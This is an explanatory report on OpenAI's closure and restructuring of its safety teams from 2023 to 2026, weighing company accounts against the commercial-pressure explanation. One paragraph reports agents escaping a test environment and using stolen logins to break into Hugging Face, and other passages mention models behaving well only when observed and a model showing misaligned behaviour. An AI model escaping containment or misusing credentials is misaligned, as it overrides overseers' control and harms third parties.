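# The disbanding of safety teams at AI companies and the commercial-pressure explanation

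## What safety teams do, and what it means to disband one

A frontier AI company, or frontier lab, develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the best known of these companies, and Anthropic and Google are among its main rivals. The companies earn money by selling access to their models. They also employ people to find out how the models could do harm and to make that harm less likely. A safety team is a named group whose main job is this work.

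Since 2023 several frontier labs have closed safety teams, merged them or moved their staff elsewhere, OpenAI most often. The companies usually call the change integration, meaning that safety staff and duties move into the research or product teams. Many researchers, including some who led the teams, give the commercial-pressure explanation, which is that the teams lost out to revenue, fundraising and product releases. Part of the dispute is hard to follow because "team" can refer to staff, money, duties and powers, and a company can take away some of these while keeping the rest.

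### The work inside a frontier lab

The most concrete public inventory of this work comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee and sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. He testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over Musk's claim that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. According to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live blog of the trial, Kolter said that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, divided among a safety systems team, a preparedness team, an alignment team, a model policy team and some other teams that run investigations.

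The list is more useful than the number because its groups correspond fairly well to the main kinds of safety work. The number comes from a member of the foundation's board, and it gives equal weight to very different jobs, such as drafting rules for how a chatbot should talk to teenagers and studying whether a model conceals what it is doing.

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it happens during training. People, or other models following written rules, score a model's answers, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more common. But this rewards whatever looks right to the scorer. So alignment researchers also look for models that behave well only under observation, and try to work out how people could supervise a system more capable than they are. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company closed in 2024,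 worked on that last problem. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) quoted a post by Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, describing the problem as "how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than us".

Dangerous-capability testing assesses how much damage a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. Testers give the model tasks that resemble steps in a harmful project, such as breaking into a protected computer network, and compare its performance with thresholds the company set beforehand. OpenAI publishes its thresholds, and the safeguards that go with them, in its Preparedness Framework. Its Preparedness team covered cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, and systems that escape control or improve themselves, according to *Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI*, an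 August 2026 report by the Hungarian news site PCWPlus. In early August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), from the technology news site TNW.

Safety teams also work on safeguards for products, such as filters that block certain requests or answers, protections for younger users, and monitoring that catches people who use a model for fraud or hacking. Kolter lists a safety systems team, which works on guardrails and evaluations, and investigations teams, which presumably catch much of the misuse. The items on OpenAI's *Safety* news page for October and November 2026 give a fair idea of the output. They include new protections for teenagers, an account of "false front" operations OpenAI had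 disrupted, and an addendum to a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards.

Model policy is the work of deciding what a model should do. OpenAI's model policy team writes the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, including when to refuse and whose instructions take priority. Alignment researchers and product teams then try to make the models match it.

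The last kind of work, advice on readiness and ethics, is the least tied to any particular model. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team was the main example. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified at the same trial that the team thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and worried especially about a few companies controlling a disproportionate share of AI capability (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). No group in Kolter's inventory has this as its stated job, though he said other teams now do some of the research that once belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

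Safety work also covers a model's whole life, starting well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, begins with sealed test environments during research, then covers alignment tests and close monitoring while the company uses a model internally, and finally turns to misuse after release. The early stages matter because AI agents can cause harm even during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its own agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

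### Five things a team holds

To compare cases, this report counts a team as disbanded when it stops being a unit with its own lead and remit, whether or not its staff and tasks continue elsewhere. Under this deliberately narrow definition, disbanding is one of several kinds of reorganisation, and it may or may not involve losing anything of value. Determining whether it did requires looking separately at what happened to the team's people, compute and budget, remit, authority over releases, and reporting line.

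Staff losses are the easiest effect of a disbanding to count, but probably the least informative. By TNW's account, nobody appears to have lost a job when OpenAI divided up the Preparedness team's work in July 2026. OpenAI also let members of the two teams it closed in 2024 look for other posts in the company. Campbell looked, saw no opening for the work she wanted to do, and left. A company can therefore keep every employee it can and still lose the people who cared most about their old work.

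Compute is the computing capacity that a lab uses to train, run and study its models. Safety researchers need it because many of their experiments involve training or running large models, and product teams want the same chips. OpenAI announced Superalignment in 2023 with a pledge of 20% of the company's compute, as TNW noted in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Once a team with such a pledge closes, it is unclear who could still claim the share. A team can also lack compute while it exists. When Leike left OpenAI, he criticised the company for putting too little computing power into the problem Superalignment was meant to solve.

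A team's remit is the set of questions it has to answer, and it is most useful when one identifiable person is responsible for all of it. At OpenAI, a named team used to be responsible for judging whether a model had reached a critical threshold, so regulators, reporters and the company's own staff could identify afterwards which team had made that judgement. Under the arrangement that replaced it, biological risk and cyber risk have separate owners. Each owner may know the subject better than a general team did, but a danger that spans two subjects, or belongs to neither, can easily end up with no one responsible for it.

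Release authority is the power to delay or stop the release of a model. A safety team may hold this power itself or give its findings to someone who does. At OpenAI, Kolter's committee sits above the individual teams, and Kolter testified that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". A request is weaker than a veto, but executives who ignored a formal request would have to do so knowingly. Neither a request nor a veto can delay a model that nobody submits for review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. This was one side's claim, and the expert witness who commented on it did so on the assumption that Molo would prove it.

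The line of reporting determines who hears a team's findings first and who sets its leader's pay and priorities. It therefore affects the team's independence, meaning its ability to reach and report findings without the approval of those who want to release the model. In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Chen wanted safety staff involved earlier in decisions about models, but critics answered that a team inside research has less leverage to block a launch. The two sides would have had a real disagreement even if the teams' staff, budget and duties had stayed the same.

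### Kinds of reorganisation

In the simplest kind of disbanding, the company dissolves the team and nobody takes over its work. Clear cases are rare because some of the research nearly always continues elsewhere. The closure of AGI Readiness may come closest. Kolter's "some" implies that part of the old research stopped, and Campbell told the jury that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve "without that kind of work being done". Advice of that sort is perhaps the easiest work to drop, since no test result or product launch depends on it.

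Much more often, at least by their own accounts, companies close the team but move its people and tasks to other teams. OpenAI said in 2024 that Superalignment's work would continue in closer connection with its research teams. Whether such work survives depends mostly on its compute and remit, which an organisation chart does not show very well.

The Preparedness case shows why the definition of disbanding has to depend on whether a team keeps its own lead and remit. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team and given its duties to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, and pointed to research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all under the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, specialists are in charge of separate subjects. If Preparedness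 no longer has its own lead and remit, OpenAI disbanded it in the sense used here, even if every specialist is still at work. OpenAI's best reply would be that Jain is now the one person accountable for this work, one level higher up.

When a company merges safety teams under another executive, the teams may keep their names, members and tasks but have a new leader. The July 2026 move to Glaese was a merger of this kind. Such a change can look minor from outside, and its effects may appear only when a safety finding conflicts with a launch date.

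A team can also continue after losing its leader. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in that same reorganisation, and Jain took over as interim head. The more a team's authority depended on its leader personally, the more it loses when that leader leaves, because a successor may not have the standing to tell a chief executive that a model is not ready.

Disbanding is hardest to see when a team empties through resignations, because the company has nothing to announce. Members leave one at a time, the company fills few of the posts, and the team stays on the organization chart with a fraction of its former staff. Even one departure can matter a great deal when that person handles a whole task. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026, had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader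 who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Dismissals can shrink a team in the same way. Later that week, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. Chan reports that Balesni had been working on the company's commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. No team closed in either case, so a list of disbanded teams would not include them.

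A company's announcement about a safety team can leave it unclear what has changed, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a lab called Alder has a twelve-person team that tests whether its models could help users with biological weapons. The team has 5% of Alder's compute and direct access to the chief executive. Its lead signs every risk assessment, and the team can hold a release until the lead has signed. Alder then announces, "Our biosecurity team is joining Research, so that safety shapes our models from the start."

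In one version of what follows, the whole team moves together. The lead still signs, the team keeps its compute and its power to hold a release, and findings still go straight to the chief executive. All five things are intact, and little has changed except where the team sits. In the other version, four research groups each take three testers and a share of the compute. Nobody now signs for biological risk as a whole. The power to hold a release lapses because releases no longer wait for a signature, and the testers take their findings to group heads whose own models are due to launch. The remit, the release authority and the reporting line are gone. The announcement is accurate in both versions, and the headcount is twelve before and after.

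### The cases in brief

Most of the dates below come from TNW and Axios. According to The Mendocino Voice's summary of Campbell's testimony, OpenAI told staff about both 2024 closures at the end of that year. But Axios reported the end of Superalignment in May, when it happened, so the table uses May. The entries for Google and Meta come from a single sentence in Axios about reorganisations that "spread or scattered" safety and responsibility staff.

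| Company | Team | Created | Changed | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superalignment | 2023 | Closed, May 2024 | Deeper integration with research teams |
| OpenAI | AGI Readiness | Unclear | Closed, October 2024 | None in TNW's report |
| OpenAI | Mission Alignment | About October 2024 | Closed, February 2026 | None in TNW's report |
| OpenAI | Safety teams as a whole | Various | Merged with research under one executive, July 2026 | Earlier, more direct role in model and launch decisions |
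| OpenAI | Preparedness | 2023 | Work split by subject, end of July 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding it | "Streamlining" |
| Google | Safety and responsibility staff | Unclear | Reorganised by May 2024 | Work belongs throughout the company, not in a silo |
| Meta | Safety and responsibility staff | Unclear | Reorganised by May 2024 | Work belongs throughout the company, not in a silo |

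## The Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, closed in 2024

OpenAI closed two safety teams in 2024, Superalignment in May and AGI Readiness in October. The teams, which people often cite together, did very different work, and their leaders left on very different terms. Superalignment ran experiments, had a public deadline and relied on compute that OpenAI had publicly promised. When one of its leaders left, he complained that the team had struggled to get that compute. The leader of AGI Readiness, which gave advice, thanked the company and recommended it as a place to work. His reasons for leaving mostly concerned the limits of working inside any AI company.

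### A four-year plan

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the team's goal as solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". The company believed that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade.

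They were concerned that training rewards whatever looks right to the people scoring a model's answers. If a model produces a long piece of research that nobody on the staff can check, the scores mostly measure how convincing it looks.

Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert, make sure they could trust it, and then run it at huge scale on this harder problem. Most of the team's own research was therefore about trust. One part, scalable oversight, used AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. Another, generalisation, studied whether a model trained on easy tasks, which people can grade, would behave as intended on tasks they can't. The team also planned to search inside models for signs of trouble, and to train some models to misbehave on purpose to test whether its methods caught them. Leike told the podcaster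 Daniel Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the team would give such a model a harmless goal, such as persuading someone to say a catchphrase, so that it could do no damage if it succeeded.

Leike also said the plan needed so much compute because copies of the automated researcher would do most of the work, and every copy needs chips to run on. The team had about 20 people, and he thought it unlikely to pass 100 before the four years were up. He described the strategy as a bet on "turning compute into alignment". A team that writes policy, by contrast, needs very few chips. Leike wanted to know within two years which techniques to use, and to have the automated researcher mostly finished within three. If the team missed its goal, he told Filan, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal". OpenAI closed the team after ten months, much too early to tell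 whether it would meet that goal.

Leike was thinking about commercial pressure well before he had any public quarrel with OpenAI. He asked Filan to imagine a model that could earn a billion dollars a week, while alignment experts were still worried about it but had only inconclusive results. Each week of delay would cost another billion, and the experts' case for waiting would get no stronger. He proposed getting much better at measuring how aligned a model is, so that the decision would depend less on anyone's resolve.

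### What 20% of the compute meant

OpenAI worded its compute promise in two ways on the same page. At the top, after introducing the new team, the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and said it expected "many teams to contribute". So readers could not be sure when the compute would arrive or who would get it.

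The words "to date" do at least specify what the 20% is a share of. Leike told Filan that they covered all the compute OpenAI had access to in July 2023, plus everything it had put in purchase orders for. When Filan asked whether the share would stay the same as OpenAI bought more, Leike said that it depended on how things went, and that the team might need much less or might have to ask for more. So Leike, who co-led the team, did not think it had a fifth of all future compute. But the South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which leaves out "to date" and makes the promise sound like a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

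OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute could be much larger if it applied to each year's use rather than to the compute secured by July 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by then and used 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over the next four years, for a total of 4,000. A fifth of the compute secured by July 2023 is 20 units, or 0.5% of the total. A fifth of each year's use is 20 + 60 + 180 + 540 = 800 units, or forty times as much.

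The schedule was just as unclear. A source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. In the same made-up units, the readings come out like this:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
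| 20% of the 2023 compute, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the 2023 compute, mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the 2023 compute, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's use | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

Reading the pledge as 20% of the 2023 compute every year is natural for anyone who thinks of compute as chips, because a company that sets aside a fifth of its chips can keep using them for years.

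The schedule matters far more than the base for judging how OpenAI treated Superalignment, because the team lasted only ten months. In the first year of this example, a fifth of the 2023 compute and a fifth of current use are both 20 units, but the team could expect anywhere from 2 to 20 units depending on the schedule. Critics of OpenAI tend to concentrate on "to date" because it makes such a large difference by the fourth year.

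### The refused requests

Kahn's investigation appeared in Fortune on 21 May 2024, a few days after OpenAI closed the Superalignment team. He spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

They also said that OpenAI allocated compute through a budget it revised every quarter, and that Superalignment's share was far below 20%. Between budgets, researchers could request extra capacity, known inside the company as "flex" compute. Superalignment asked repeatedly, and senior managers routinely refused. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

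In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. But one source said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. They said that Sutskever had no role in directing the team after that, and that nobody else on it had enough influence to win the argument over compute. One source said the shortage had been there from the start. If so, the board conflict can explain only part of it.

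This is decent evidence, but it has limits. The sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and they gave no figures for how much compute the team received. They also seem to have been sympathetic to the team, and most research groups at an AI company would probably say they need more chips. Still, six people gave the same basic account, Leike had already complained about compute under his own name, and refused requests are a much more specific allegation than a general feeling of neglect.

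The team's low share of compute in 2024 is weak evidence by itself that OpenAI broke its promise. The company couldn't deliver four years of compute in ten months, and a plan that left most of it until the last year would have looked much like what the sources described. Stronger evidence is that the team was receiving far less than 20% and, according to the sources, OpenAI still routinely turned down its requests for more. If OpenAI planned to provide the compute later, nobody seems to have told the team.

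OpenAI gave its explanation that summer, after five US senators wrote to Altman. The senators asked in *Letter to OpenAI* (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024), dated 22 July, whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources to research on AI safety" and, if not, what the percentage was. Their wording was looser than the original commitment because it left out "secured to date" and referred to AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment.

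Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman went a little further in a 1 August post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, saying the company had committed at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company" and adding "as we said last july".

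That only partly matches what OpenAI said in July 2023. The company wrote that many teams would contribute, so it never clearly promised the full 20% to the Superalignment team. But it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and on the same page it described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. Leike told Filan in 2023 that more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, were already working on aligning OpenAI's products, partly because ChatGPT needed it to be a good product. If their compute counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could keep much of its promise about superintelligence through work it already needed to do to sell a chatbot. On the most forgiving schedule, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the promise.

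### Two resignations and a reply

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024 and did not complain about safety. According to Fortune (2024), he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He endorsed its leaders and his own successor, Jakub Pachocki, and said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. He later founded his own AI company.

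His statement counts against the idea that both leaders resigned in protest, though perhaps only slightly. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who broke them could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. A former employee's silence therefore meant very little, but the agreements would not explain active praise so easily.

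Leike also resigned that week, and on Friday 17 May he gave his reasons in a thread on X. It contained several separate claims, and some are much easier to check than others. In the version that Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported, together with the passages in Kahn's later article, the main points were:

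- He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about "the company's core priorities" for quite some time, and they had finally reached a breaking point.
- For the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind". It was sometimes short of compute, and it was finding its research harder and harder to do.
- For years, OpenAI had let its safety culture and procedures take second place to "shiny products".
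- OpenAI carried an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity, and was long overdue in getting serious about the implications of AGI.
- OpenAI's employees could still "ship" the cultural change the company needed, and he was counting on them to do it.

Other people have backed up only Leike's claim about compute, which he put more mildly than Kahn's sources did. He wrote that the team had "sometimes" struggled for compute in recent months. His claim about culture is much broader and covers years. Leike had been at OpenAI since early 2021, so he was in a position to judge, but he named no product that the company should have held back and no test that it had skipped, which leaves outsiders little besides his identity by which to assess the claim.

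Altman replied the same day, saying Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. On Saturday, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed with a longer reply, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* (Altman and Brockman, 2024). They wrote that they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They promised rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", and said OpenAI would keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales". They did not answer the complaint about compute.

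Kahn took the reply to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was building, and do less theoretical work on how to make later, more powerful ones safe. He may be right about the emphasis, but the two sides were closer on method than the exchange suggests. Leike had told Filan that if his team did its job well, its techniques should help align GPT-5, and that this was how the team would find out whether its work was useful, which is also a feedback loop. The two sides disagreed about how much to spend on problems that no current product had.

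After Leike's resignation, OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. It told Axios that the integration had begun "weeks ago". If so, it began before either leader announced that he was leaving, and their departures alone don't explain it. This timing fits the company's account, in which it had already decided that integration was better, but it also fits the possibility that Leike left partly because OpenAI was breaking up his team.

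John Schulman, another cofounder, was to take over Leike's responsibilities, according to a Verge report cited by TechYes. By late August, both men had left OpenAI for Anthropic. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was more open to the new structure than most commentators, but he also thought critics had good reason to doubt whether it would give safety enough priority.

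### Kokotajlo's count

The best-known estimate of the losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance research at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left, a loss of nearly half in a matter of months.

The evidence for the departures themselves is fairly solid. Goldman names eight people who left in addition to Sutskever and Leike, including Schulman. Another of the eight, Collin Burns, had led the research on generalisation that Leike described to Filan as a new pillar of the team's methods.

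The totals are less reliable. Kokotajlo decided who counted as working on AGI safety, and he had left the company four months earlier, although he still had friends there. Superalignment had about 25 people when OpenAI closed it, so his count of 30 can't have included many from other teams, and it left out the people who worked on the safety of current products. Those who left OpenAI also did not necessarily stop doing safety research, and Kokotajlo said that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could continue with similar projects. He didn't give a turnover rate for OpenAI's other researchers over the same months, which would help a lot because AI researchers change jobs often.

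Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, though he could not speak for all of them. OpenAI's spokesperson did not offer a different figure and said the company was proud of its safety record. Meyer (2024), repeating the estimate in October in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, which would be a much larger group than the one Kokotajlo had counted.

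### AGI Readiness and Miles Brundage

Meyer was writing about Miles Brundage, who announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years and that the company was breaking up his team. Brundage was senior advisor for AGI readiness, and his job was to tell OpenAI's executives and board how prepared the company and the rest of the world were to handle increasingly powerful AI. Teams he had led over the years also started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and drove its first several system cards.

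Brundage, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, gave several overlapping reasons for leaving and said it was hard to rank them. He lacked time for some of the research he thought important. So many people scrutinised OpenAI's publications that he found it difficult to write about everything he wanted to. He wanted to be less biased, and to seem less biased, because he thought people were right to question policy ideas from someone with a financial stake in them. He also felt he had done much of what he came to do. He had told the executives and the board what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness for AGI from outside.

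Brundage came closest to a grievance when he wrote about publishing, and he qualified it immediately. He wrote that he had not always agreed with OpenAI's decisions, but that some limits were reasonable in industry and he had helped to write the company's policies. For him, the limits had "become too much". Meyer's summary, that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on Brundage's research, is stronger than what Brundage wrote.

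Brundage's departure is often listed next to Leike's, but Brundage did not say that OpenAI had refused his team resources, broken a promise to it, or closed it to get products out faster. He did write that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but he added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a separate question. He warned that AI companies would not necessarily give safety the attention it deserves, partly because their private interests differ from society's, and said he was not commenting on OpenAI specifically. He also thought that, in most cases, people who could get a job at OpenAI should take it.

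Brundage had reasons to be tactful. Altman was one of the people who commented on drafts of the post, as Meyer points out, and OpenAI had offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for his next project. He had not decided whether to accept, because the offers might compromise his independence or make people doubt it. The post may well understate his criticisms, so its praise of OpenAI deserves less weight, but that doesn't justify attributing to him an accusation he chose not to make.

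Meyer suggests a more ordinary explanation. Brundage's job had been shrinking for some time as OpenAI hired senior people above or alongside him, which people in Silicon Valley call "getting layered". Some of his policy work had gone to Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, two executives with backgrounds in politics. His economic research group was going to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and Meyer wondered whether that finally led Brundage to leave. Meyer was guessing, and Brundage had not responded to his questions. But the explanation would show how Brundage's job could have narrowed without anyone at OpenAI deciding to care less about safety.

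All of this concerns why Brundage left, and there is surprisingly little on why OpenAI closed the team. In its statement to Meyer, the company wished him well and did not mention the team. OpenAI may have seen no point in keeping the advisory group without Brundage. Or he may have left partly because the group was already breaking up, since by his account the economists had recently stopped being part of it.

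### What the closures took away

OpenAI disbanded both teams, in the sense that neither remained a unit with its own lead and remit. The losses were quite different, however, and in Superalignment's case much of the damage came before the closure.

Records of who stayed at OpenAI after the closures are incomplete. Superalignment lost its two leaders within a week and several well-known researchers over the following three months. AGI Readiness lost Brundage and later Rosie Campbell. Nobody has published a full list of where the others went.

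The clearest loss was Superalignment's claim to compute. If Kahn's sources are right, the team never had the resources that OpenAI seemed to have promised, so closing it did not take them away. But while the team existed, Leike could point to the promise and ask for his share. By August, Altman was describing the 20% as being for the whole company, and it is hard to see which researcher could then have claimed it. AGI Readiness had no such promise to lose, and Brundage did not complain about money.

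Only some of the two teams' work clearly continued. OpenAI still did alignment research after May 2024, and by Zico Kolter's account it still had an alignment team two years later. But Sutskever and Leike had committed to a specific goal with a 2027 deadline. Schulman took over Leike's responsibilities and left within months, and it is unclear who, if anyone, is now responsible for that goal. AGI Readiness's economists moved under Chatterji, and Brundage helped move some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team that Josh Achiam was building. Others went elsewhere. Such a split most easily loses the overall question Brundage had put to the board, whether OpenAI as a whole was ready, since an economist, for example, can study jobs well without having to answer it.

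Neither team seems to have had any power to stop a release. Leike's researchers worked on problems that future models would pose, and Brundage gave advice. Leike told Filan that his researchers were badly placed to audit OpenAI because they were not independent of it. As far as these two teams were concerned, OpenAI could release a model about as freely in November 2024 as in April. In between, it added some oversight, the safety and security committee that Kolter now chairs.

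AGI Readiness's biggest loss was probably its access to the company's leaders. Brundage advised executives and board members, while a researcher who joins another team normally reports to that team's head. Superalignment once had better access than almost any group at OpenAI because one of its leaders was the chief scientist and sat on the board. It lost that access in November 2023, six months before the company told anyone that the team was closing.

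## Mission Alignment, Preparedness and the 2026 reorganisation at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2026 changes are harder to classify than its undisputed closure of Superalignment and AGI Readiness in 2024. In February 2026 the company disbanded Mission Alignment, which may not have been a safety team. In July it put its safety teams under a research executive, and several of their leaders left. At the end of that month it changed Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI and the Financial Times have given conflicting accounts of whether the team still exists.

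### Mission Alignment

The technology newsletter Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* (February 2026) that OpenAI had broken up the team early that year and moved its seven employees to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI attributed the change to routine reorganisation, but it disbanded the team, which was left with no lead, remit or members.

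It is less clear that OpenAI disbanded a safety team. Platformer describes a group created in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Altman announced that Achiam would lead it on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati said she was leaving. Promoting the mission might mean reminding staff of it or explaining it to the public, which would not count as studying, measuring or reducing harm from the company's models. But a job posting for the team described alignment research, which would count.

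Journalists have not agreed on how to classify Mission Alignment. Gizmodo, a technology news site, wrote in July 2026 that it seemed to be the successor to Superalignment. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, published in August, grouped it with AGI Readiness as a forerunner of Preparedness. TNW omitted it from its list of the safety structures that OpenAI had dismantled.

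The link between Mission Alignment and Superalignment is the hardest to defend. Superalignment had about 25 people, a technical goal with a deadline and a public promise of compute. Mission Alignment started four months after Superalignment closed, had a leader from outside that team and ended with seven people. OpenAI also had a separate head of alignment by 2026, so alignment research clearly continued elsewhere in the company. AGI Readiness is a more plausible predecessor, because Miles Brundage helped move some of its projects to Achiam when OpenAI broke it up. If that is the right comparison, Mission Alignment was a safety team only in the loose sense that AGI Readiness was, since it worked on a broad question about the company and had little to measure. It probably belongs on a list of closed safety teams, with a note that its classification is uncertain.

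The closure seems to have led to few departures, at least at first, but it seems to have had more effect on the team's remit. Achiam may have kept some of that remit as chief futurist. In early July, however, he told colleagues that he was leaving after nine years of safety research at OpenAI, so any part he had kept lost its owner within about five months.

### The July merger

In the week Achiam resigned, OpenAI also made a much bigger change by putting its safety teams under Mia Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff about the move in a memo, which Zeff saw and reported on for Wired on 10 July. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving.

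The merger did put safety under research, as critics say, but Glaese was already OpenAI's head of alignment and a vice-president of research, not a product executive. The worry about leverage is more about her new post than about her. If she is responsible for both the research that makes models more capable and the checks on those models, she will have to settle alone some conflicts that two executives might otherwise have argued out in front of Chen.

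Chen's reasons are worth reading closely. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had "come down greatly", and that the company therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". As a case for integration this makes sense. If models come out every few weeks, a separate team that reviews each one at the end becomes a queue. But Chen was also telling his staff that the company's speed had made safety harder to manage, and in the passages Zeff quotes he treats the speed as fixed and the organisation as the thing to adjust. (Whether integration does cope better with a fast schedule is a separate question.)

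OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier that week, and by its own account the model showed concerning kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

Heidecke joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) lists his work as alignment, reward systems that score a model against written rules, and the tests for dangerous capabilities that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires. So the job already included Preparedness work when Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, about three weeks before OpenAI changed the Preparedness team too.

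Zeff reported that Heidecke left after the reorganisation, but not why. OpenAI seems to have kept his job, since Jain took it on an interim basis and Stan reported that the company was looking for a permanent replacement. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* described the role as passing to an executive in charge of both research and safety, which seems wrong, or at least too simple. The head of safety systems did, however, now rank below Glaese. Heidecke may have objected to that, or he may have wanted to leave anyway. Gizmodo criticised the turnover but conceded that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. It suggested, more generously, that the industry is young and the points at which a company needs safety checks keep changing.

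The merger changed the reporting line but did not disband any team under the definition used for the earlier cases. Safety systems still had a head, and no team was reported to have lost its name or members that week.

Besides Heidecke and Achiam, OpenAI lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams at the company and also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). In August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year.

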